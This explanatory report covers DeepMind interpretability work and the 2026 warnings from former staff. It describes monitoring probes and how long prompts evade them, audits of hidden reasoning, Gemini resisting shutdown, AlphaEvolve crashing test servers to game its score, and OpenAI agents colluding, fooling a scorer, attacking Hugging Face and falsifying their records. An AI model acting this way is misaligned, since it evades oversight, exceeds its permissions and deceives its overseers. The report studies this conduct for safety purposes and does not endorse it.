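Chughtai and Bushnaq proposed using more information about the network, for example by decomposing several layers together or by using gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each activation changes. One commenter pointed out that gradients solve the x² example because they always point along the direction that the next layer reads. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, also use more than one set of activations, but Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed with another commenter that the standard versions share some of the autoencoders' problems. A more radical option was to decompose the weights instead of the activations, which Apollo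 Research was already trying.

### DeepMind's change of plan

All these remedies called for more ambitious methods. Eleven months later, Chughtai co-authored a different response, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It announced that over the previous year DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI. The next day, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the post and a companion piece as the team's current thinking. The field survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists Engels second and Chughtai fifth among its eight authors.

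The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They derived it from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to make the model less aware of being tested. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent.

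This didn't require a detailed understanding of Sonnet's computations, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector. But the result depends on the vector having removed only the awareness of tests. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the vector might also have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour, though they didn't think it had.

They recommended that researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help with safety, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers more confident of reaching the goal. If the goal is to stop future models behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. If the goal is to find hidden aims, one team can train an aim into a model and another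 can try to discover it without being told what it is.

A proxy can also mislead. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could pass its benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team thought it reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until researchers had better natural examples, and referred readers to the paper on evaluating deception detectors that Chughtai helped write.

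### Simple methods first

Nanda and colleagues also advised researchers to try the simplest method first, including methods that don't look inside the model. They had followed this advice in an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. While solving maths problems, the model received a warning that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

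The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept being shut down. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without using any interpretability tools. In later tests by Palisade Research, some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

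Reading a model's written reasoning becomes less useful as models do more without writing their reasoning out. This is a weakness in a programme meant to prepare for more capable systems, though the team did not propose to rely on this method alone.

### Why the team gave up on complete explanations

The team had been disappointed by progress on reverse engineering, both its own and other people's. The obstacles it listed included superposition, especially when a feature is spread over several layers, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part researchers have removed. The error in sparse autoencoders also showed no sign of going away, as Engels's measurements had suggested. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, because it never knew how useful a given improvement was. It had learned far more from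 tests on practical tasks.

Most circuit research explains how a network produces a single token, but newer models reason at length and use software tools before they answer. The companion post estimated that a model with about 50 layers can perform roughly 100 sequential steps for one token, but 100,000 over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The model also picks each token partly at random, so a small change early on can lead to quite different reasoning.

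Nanda and colleagues suspected that networks have some readable structure that explains the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Nearly all the field's successes had come from the readable part. The researchers were willing to leave the rest unexplained, partly because they thought AGI might arrive within two to five years and wanted research that would be useful by then.

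The team said that reverse engineering should continue as one of several approaches. But the companion post dropped the goal of using interpretability to prove that a model is aligned. It proposed the easier task of investigating a particular bad action to find out whether the model was scheming or confused, and acknowledged that this does not help with a model that seems aligned but may be deceptive. Engels and Chughtai publicly called near-complete reverse engineering "far out of reach" nine months before they warned that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe.

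### The case for full understanding

In the first long comment on the team's post, a commenter objected to its emphasis on measurable benefits, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans expected to work within ten years. The team had already responded to this objection in an appendix, writing "We think this might be true!" Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but they thought that most interpretability researchers already preferred such work and that the next person to join should do something more practical. David Bau, one of Chughtai's co-authors on the open-problems review, published a reply defending curiosity.

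*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers some evidence that understanding neural networks eventually proves useful. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus invented a way to see which parts of an image a network responds to, and used it to build a record-setting image classifier. Later research on how language models copy repeated text led to better designs for an alternative type of network. Both examples are improvements in capability, so they support the value of basic research more than its value for safety.

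The fullest defence came from Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compared practical methods to finding a software fault by printing out values one at a time. Gao compared full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer all at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also argued that full understanding would be more likely to carry over to future systems, because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail.

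Gao disputed that ambitious research has no way to measure progress. Researchers can test how faithful a circuit is, and every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests so far. The circuit published in 2022 for choosing "Mary" over "John" had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team had since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

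That is a very large improvement, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao's team trained new models with few connections to make them easy to interpret, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao guessed that the method could be extended to existing models and hoped to reach an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

One commenter questioned whether full understanding was a coherent goal. The commenter argued that a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If Gao would settle for explanations that are just more reliable than today's, the commenter saw little difference between Gao's goal and the pragmatic programme.

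Another commenter gave a better reason for keeping the two apart. When practical methods find a warning sign, developers change the model until the sign goes away, which may teach the model to hide the problem. Someone who understood the cause could correct it directly, and the model might find that harder to evade. The argument is strongest for the most capable systems, where a hidden problem would do the most harm, but it depends on understanding them in time.

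Anthropic's circuit tracing falls between the two programmes. Its researchers use transcoders to build a more readable approximation of a trained model, then draw a graph of how features influence one another as the model responds to one prompt. With this method they found that a model writing poetry plans its rhymes in advance. Gao classed circuit tracing as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on the largest models. Nanda and colleagues counted the discovery of planning among the field's useful partial successes and said that anyone who already has the tools should use them routinely. They also described Lindsey's team as unusually good at open-ended exploration, and reported that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

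### The dispute in 2026

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also turned from seeking complete explanations to near-term safety work, as Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explained. Both teams expect this work to be useful soon, but their agreement can't settle whether full understanding is possible.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique that appeared after Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, argues that the new programme judges interpretability against simpler methods that ignore a model's internals. According to the critique, only research that outperforms those methods then survives, even if it explains very little. It gives the autoencoders as an example, because their descriptions can be made up and researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to which words. Still, Anthropic's examination of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests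 that the autoencoders can help with an audit without explaining how the model works.

Ambitious research has continued on a smaller scale. In January 2026 one group published AlgZoo, a collection of networks for others to explain. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, and nobody had yet fully interpreted them. Physicists and interpretability researchers also held a workshop on ambitious research, which the organisers wrote up in June.

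## The misuse probes both helped build for Gemini

By January 2026, Google had begun running probes inside Gemini, its main family of AI models, to detect people asking for help with cyberattacks. Engels and Chughtai both worked on the research behind these probes, which put into a product the practical approach their team had defended a month earlier. Before leaving Google DeepMind, they also audited a new kind of language model and worked on how models learn bad behavior in training.

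János Kramár, Engels, Zheng Wang, Chughtai, Rohin Shah, Nanda and Arthur Conmy describe the probe research in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Conmy proposed the project and ran most of the final tests. Kramár made the first findings about which probe designs handle long inputs. Engels wrote the first draft and ran an automated search for better probes. Chughtai had a smaller part, building the initial program for the automated adversarial tests and giving feedback on the paper.

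### Cheap monitoring at scale

Training models to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own, so companies also monitor what users ask. A second language model can read every prompt, but it may double the cost of the service if it is about as capable as the first. A probe adds very little to the cost.

Cyberattacks are hard to detect because harmful and legitimate requests look similar. A student and a criminal might ask nearly the same question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Ordinary programming requests also somewhat resemble attacks, and are far more common. Kramár and colleagues therefore scored each detector by a weighted average of its error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security.

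They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on different kinds of input, including conversations that gradually turn harmful and prompts padded with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Activations for prompts this long don't fit in the memory of the training chips, and including long prompts in the training data made training 22 times as expensive. So the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

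### How a long prompt hides a short request

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, while harmless tokens score −1. On its own, the request averages 5, and the probe flags it. If the user adds 980 tokens of harmless code, the average becomes

(20 × 5 − 980 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.88

The probe now misses the request, although the request's wording hasn't changed. In the tests, a linear probe of this kind missed 99 percent of the long attacks.

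Engels's earlier study of sparse autoencoders had introduced what is now called an attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more heavily than others. It has a similar weakness because its weights must add up to 1. A suspicious token with 150 times the weight of an ordinary one has 60 percent of the weight in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 0.015 percent in a prompt of a million. The attention probe missed 10 percent of short attacks and 88 percent of long ones.

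Another solution is to use only the highest score. The researchers' MultiMax probe passes each token's activations through a small network to get a vector yⱼ, measures it along several learned directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and adds up the highest value found for each direction:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Harmless text can't lower this score but can raise it, because each extra token might happen to score high. If one harmless token in a million scored high enough to trigger the probe, a 100-token prompt would have a 0.01 percent chance of causing a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt would have about a 59 percent chance. One MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

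The design that the researchers selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is its weight. Text outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single stray token usually has less influence because the probe averages it with its neighbours.

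The table compares this "rolling" probe with the main alternatives. One is an older design that keeps a running average of token scores, giving half the weight to the newest token, and uses the highest average as the final score. For tokens that score 0, 4 and 4, the running average is 0, then 2, then 3, so the final score is 3.

| Detector | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
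|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Probe from automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
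| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

The rolling probe performed almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts and took less compute to train. It beat the older designs in more than 99 percent of resampled comparisons, but the data showed no clear difference between it and the probe found by automated search. Its advantage was limited to cases where the test inputs differed from the training inputs. On academic datasets where the two were alike, an ordinary attention probe did at least as well.

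In the main results, both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower weighted error than any probe, although the paper in places describes the best probes as more accurate than the language models. Under an earlier weighting, which gave missed attacks one-fifth as much importance, the rolling probe did better, with an error of 0.88 percent compared with 0.94 percent for Pro and 1.32 percent for Flash. The best detector therefore depends on how many missed attacks a company will accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. The paper's more cautious claim, that the probes perform comparably to the language models at a small fraction of the cost, is well supported. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

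Probes did worse on conversations that became harmful over several turns. The rolling probe missed 26 percent of these, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, perhaps because the training data contained only 41 such attacks.

### Automating the search for better probes

Engels looked for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. He started it with an attention probe, and it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Early in the run it rediscovered MultiMax, with an added step that weights the directions. The final version also takes the lowest values into account and is more complicated in several other ways.

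The best design cut the weighted error from 3.53 to 2.53 percent. This result is less clean than the rolling probe's, because AlphaEvolve received feedback based partly on long prompts, even though the probes it designed did not train on them. The researchers found that the design also worked well on another model with different data, and took this as a sign that the feedback had not seriously biased the result.

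The search needed a lot of human supervision. Some of its apparent progress was luck, since a probe's score depends partly on its random starting weights. Late in the run, the programs began including comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts included a request for crazy suggestions. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve learned to raise its score by crashing the servers that ran the test, because the researchers had counted a missing response as a success. They changed the scoring, but wrote that surprising failures of this kind were common.

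Kramár and colleagues concluded that AI can already automate some safety research, at least where success is measured numerically. Engels, who later warned about AI systems that build their successors, also saw during the project how a system could improve its score in ways nobody intended.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model

A company can combine a probe that takes little compute with a more accurate language model in a two-stage arrangement called a cascade. The probe handles the clear cases and passes the rest to the language model. The company sets two thresholds for the probe's score, for example 0.1 and 0.9. The system then accepts a prompt that scores 0.03, flags one that scores 0.97, and sends one that scores 0.5 to the language model for a decision.

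To find good thresholds, the researchers started with a system that sent every prompt to the language model. They then moved the prompts with the most extreme scores to the probe, always choosing the change that added the least error for each language model call it avoided. Some changes reduced the error because the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either the probe or the language model alone.

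The best combination of the rolling probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone. The share of prompts sent to Flash is 8 percent in the paper's main text but about 3 percent in an appendix. Even at 8 percent, a service that receives a million prompts would call Flash only 80,000 times. At a cheaper setting, the combination still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, so the savings are much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Flash also worked better with the probe than the more expensive Pro did at every level of spending.

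### What reached users

The research informed the misuse probes that Google added to the public versions of Gemini. A separate engineering group did much of the work. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, adding the probes was "quite a complex change in production" because it affected many parts of Google's infrastructure, and it helped that the company's safety framework had prompted people to start well before the probes were needed. Kramár and colleagues do not say which design Google chose, what happens after a probe flags a prompt, or how much misuse the probes have stopped.

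Their study covers only one kind of misuse and only the user's side of the conversation. Probes applied to the model's answers might catch harm that isn't obvious from the request. People who disguise their requests can still get past all of these detectors, and the new designs do little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

These probes also address a different problem from the one in Engels and Chughtai's warnings. They detect what a person wants from the model, which security experts can usually judge by reading the request, so researchers can collect reliable examples and measure how often a probe is wrong. A model with aims of its own could do harm in response to an innocent request, which a misuse probe isn't designed to flag. Researchers would need a different probe for that, and, as Chughtai had argued in his work on deception detectors, they lack examples of models known to have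 such aims. The Gemini probes are good evidence that activations can help with a well-defined safety problem, but much weaker evidence that anyone can verify a model's aims.

### Auditing a model that doesn't write in order

Companies currently learn a good deal about a model's aims by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Most language models write one token at a time, so any long chain of reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. DiffusionGemma, an open model that DeepMind released in June 2026, instead starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along a draft of the text and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it is considering. People reading the draft can't see this blend, which weights each token by its probability. For example, if the model gives "cat" a probability of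 60 percent and "dog" 40 percent, the vector is 0.6 times the one for "cat" plus 0.4 times the one for "dog".

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested whether such a model can hide its reasoning. Engels led the project, and Chughtai ran two of its main sets of experiments. One of these measured opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation that never passes through something a person can interpret. If nobody can interpret the vectors, DiffusionGemma's depth is at most 608,016, compared with 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma model on which it is based:

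608,016 / 21,235 ≈ 28.6

If people can interpret the vectors, the figure falls to 23,571, 1.1 times Gemma's. The larger figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

To find out which figure is more realistic, the researchers removed every token with a probability below 3 percent from the blends. The model did as well as before on math, science and programming tests, so it didn't seem to need the removed information. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 real user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85 percent of these tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up in the same position or nearby. The vectors therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the final text.

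Stricter cuts harmed the model's performance, which might have meant that it was using hidden information. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a later replication, found that the model often got stuck repeating one token. A gentler sampling method with 96 revisions largely prevented this, so the cuts had probably just pushed the model into unfamiliar conditions. The replication does not rule out that the model needs the hidden information for other tasks.

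In his other experiments, Chughtai measured how well a monitor could work out from a model's written output what had influenced its behaviour. DiffusionGemma and Gemma scored about the same. But most responses spanned many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, so these tests could miss hidden reasoning within a single block.

Individual examples show that such reasoning is possible. The researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the explanation. It first wrote 9, then filled in its reasoning further down the block and changed the answer to 8. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it. The final text left out a step the model had needed, so a monitor would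 have to read the intermediate drafts to see it.

Engels and colleagues found the overall results reassuring but warned that they might not apply to models with larger blocks or different training. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues explained that many arguments for the safety of current models depend on monitoring their written reasoning. They wanted developers to run similar audits whenever a new design moves more of a model's reasoning out of readable text.

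### Where a model's bad habits come from

In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published several informal research updates. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, which appears on both men's Alignment Forum profiles, examines which stage of training shapes a model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, they reward the model for good results. The team took versions of two Gemini 3 models that had been trained only on general text and applied only SFT. On a range of safety tests, these models scored very close to the released models, which had gone through every stage of training.

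This surprised the team and suggested that fine-tuning is a good place to correct Gemini's behaviour, though the same may not be true of other companies' models. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be ineffective.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an update from Engels, found that developers often can't remove a model's bad habits by deleting the example answers that show them. The team studied several habits, including Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 and its willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, using answers written by different models. Both habits persisted when another Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly disappeared when the answers came from the data used to train Olmo 3, an open model.

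The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. About 7 percent of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing. The results for blackmail were similar with the 5 percent of prompts that involved role-play. Gemini's other answers seem to have been enough to bring the habit back, although the team could not identify what in them caused it.

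In a student project that Engels and Nanda supervised, Rosser and Lee found the same problem with milder habits in an OLMo model. Filtering out the relevant examples often had little effect on, for instance, how much the model used bold text or how often it told people that their feelings were valid.

These results bear on Engels's warning that a model with slightly wrong aims could pass them on to the next model it helps train. In the Gemini experiments, habits passed from one model to another through ordinary example answers, even after researchers had removed the most obvious of these. But these habits are not necessarily aims, and the team attributed the blackmail to Gemini's tendency to role-play. The transfer was also uneven, as the newly trained models were less confused about dates than the models they learned from but more likely to blackmail.

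Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that compares two models by sending both the same prompts and testing its guesses about how they differ. Engels and colleagues cite this line of work as Chughtai's. The agent found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. It also found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne.

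The agent was tested on behaviours the team had planted in models. One model replied in French whenever a prompt was under 30 words long. The agent worked out that short prompts triggered the French replies, and put the limit at about 175 characters. In general, it was better at identifying what had changed than at identifying the conditions that triggered the change. It almost always did better than a similar agent that could examine only one model.

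The agent did not discover that other researchers had trained one test model to assume its user was a woman. It did report other differences from the original model that seemed real, such as shorter answers and less formatting. The team attributed the failure to the test model, because the training had changed so much else about it. A developer comparing two real versions of Gemini would face the same difficulty, since they also differ in many ways unrelated to safety.

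## Why the warnings were treated as informed, and the doubts

Reporters took Chughtai and Engels seriously mainly because they had worked at Google DeepMind. Reporters described their jobs there but wrote almost nothing about their research. The timing also helped, because both men spoke within about a week of a widely discussed resignation at Anthropic, when even the heads of AI companies were calling for slower development. Some critics replied that recent incidents were familiar security failures, and others that talk of extinction was unscientific or a hoax.

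### The credentials that reporters cited

AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026) introduced Chughtai as a former DeepMind research engineer and a mathematician by training. Phoenix Tech quoted him as saying he had seen AI's development first hand at Google. Reuters quoted his description of his job as safety and alignment research and added that he had co-authored papers at DeepMind, but did not name any.

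Hindustan Times and IT Home identified Engels by his employer and team. IT Home also reported the job offers he had refused and his plans at METR. Kanchwala covered both men and relied on their safety posts. Of AFP, Reuters, Phoenix Tech, IT Home and Kanchwala, only Reuters mentioned published research, and only in half a sentence.

Readers therefore didn't learn that Chughtai had explained why nobody could yet properly test a deception detector, or that Engels had estimated how often weaker AI systems fail to control stronger ones. Both papers are more relevant to the warnings than the men's jobs on DeepMind's safety team, which show that a leading company trusted them to do this work but not what they found.

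Some outlets exaggerated the men's roles. The Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported in a headline that Google's "chief AI scientist" had quit, but neither man held that title. The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) placed Chughtai in a "growing chorus of whistleblowers", although he had revealed no wrongdoing or confidential information.

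METR's hiring of Engels is better evidence of his competence, because its staff can judge technical work and would depend on him to investigate other companies' models. The offers from Anthropic and OpenAI also suggest that specialists valued his skills. But none of these employers were endorsing his view of the risk, and reporters mostly covered the move to METR as part of his departure.

### A week of warnings

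| September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic, and two senior colleagues publicly agree with much of what he says |
| 10 | NBC News publishes its interview with Engels |
| 11 | Joe Benton explains why he left Anthropic for METR |
| 12 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development, and Engels posts his warning on X |
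| 14 | Chughtai posts his warning, and President Trump calls fears about AI a hoax |

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, people still working at Anthropic agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

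Coxon's resignation also encouraged others to speak. Benton had left Anthropic two weeks earlier and had planned to write about it at some point, but said the resignation "made me want to say more now". It may also have prompted Chughtai and Engels to speak. Coxon had written that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and Hubinger had repeated the phrase. Chughtai used it too, writing that he earnestly believed AI had the potential to kill everyone.

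Amodei's essay then made a slowdown a mainstream proposal within the industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported it, according to AFP. When Chughtai called for slower development two days later, the head of his former laboratory had publicly backed the idea, which made it harder to dismiss Chughtai as a disgruntled former employee.

The men's statements probably became news more because of their timing than because of their records. All five accounts compared above mention Coxon. Reuters called Chughtai "the latest AI researcher" to issue such a warning, and AFP described a growing list of insiders. Chughtai had left DeepMind in July, two months before reporters wrote about his departure.

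The people who gave these warnings did not all reach their concerns independently. Hubinger had been Benton's manager, Chughtai and Engels had worked on the same team, and several of the insiders cited the same incident. Their agreement is good evidence that serious concern was common among safety researchers at these companies, but these connections make it weaker evidence that the concern was correct.

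### The Hugging Face incident

The incident that most shaped the debate took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether models can use known flaws to break into software. Several models powered the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

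The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of them noticed traces of others in a shared system for installing software. On 8 July one agent used that system to set up a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

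Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents took less than four hours to work out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they believed an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent several days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

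About 700 agents eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around, so their false flags would have passed.

The agents also organised themselves surprisingly well. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some researched how to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7 percent of the records they checked, though always on a small scale.

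### What the incident shows about alignment

The agents' behaviour supports Engels's claim that current models can collude, hack into companies and hide what they have done. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could find a legitimate solution, but they tried to get a passing score using methods they knew were forbidden. Engels had seen a much simpler failure of this kind at DeepMind, when AlphaEvolve raised its score by crashing the test servers.

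The records may also help with the shortage of clear examples of strategic deception that Chughtai and his co-authors described in 2025. A year later, agents were writing plans to mislead a scorer and then acting on them. Although the scorer was a program rather than a person, the agents' intention to create a false impression is much clearer than in a role-play about a secret agent.

However, the investigation doesn't show that the agents wanted power or meant to harm people. They seem to have wanted to pass a test in which they were asked to hack. It is also hard to tell how common such behaviour is, because although about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board, many of the rest may never have found it.

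The investigation also does not explain how training produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants in order to find out. Investigators would search a model's training data for similar incidents, and might remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. Without such work, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the cause was a narrow mistake that developers can correct or something more general about how they train agents.

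The investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It also set the dates they could examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.

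Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

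In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". According to AFP, Chughtai thought the attack showed that AI could now escape human control and take dangerous actions that might result in humanity's "permanent disempowerment or death".

The first part of that statement fits the evidence, if "control" means the limits OpenAI had set on the test. The second part depends on what far more capable systems would do. Amodei predicted more specifically that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". The events of July cannot confirm this, because it depends on how quickly abilities will grow. Engels was more cautious and did not treat any single incident as especially dangerous.

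### A security problem or an alignment problem?

Some security experts saw the incidents primarily as a security problem. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, as saying that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". If the immediate danger is that agents access systems they shouldn't, better security may be an easier place to start than alignment. The article, published in Scientific American on 11 September, responded to Coxon and Hubinger, but the objection applies equally to Chughtai and Engels.

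Dinaburg had a strong objection to treating every AI break-in as an early sign of extinction. Better isolation between the agents, and between the agents and the internet, could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face regardless of the models' goals. Security engineers have decades of experience with intruders, while alignment researchers have no reliable method to apply. Dinaburg did not claim that this settled the longer-term question. He declined to predict the future and accepted that alignment looked much harder than his own work.

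Anthropic's own incidents show why security may not be the whole explanation, since its Claude models chose to use the opportunity that a faulty setup gave them. In July the company disclosed three cases in which the models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It attributed these cases more to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

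Existing defences are also designed for human attackers, who work at human speed and need sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall that if 10,000 agents coordinate, a sufficiently motivated and intelligent group will eventually find a way through. HackerOne and Trail of Bits signed an open letter, along with Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations, calling for joint work on cyberdefence.

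The two sides disagree more about how long security measures will be enough than about what to do now. A company that carefully isolates its agents is treating them as possible attackers, which makes sense only if it can't rely on their alignment. Security can compensate for this as long as the defenders can contain the agents. Engels's research on oversight suggests that containment becomes harder as agents grow more capable relative to their overseers, although the games he studied were much simpler than a real network.

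### Trump's "hoax" and the question of motive

Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September, calling the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a hoax and writing that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, presents his posts as a response to Amodei, Altman and Musk. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

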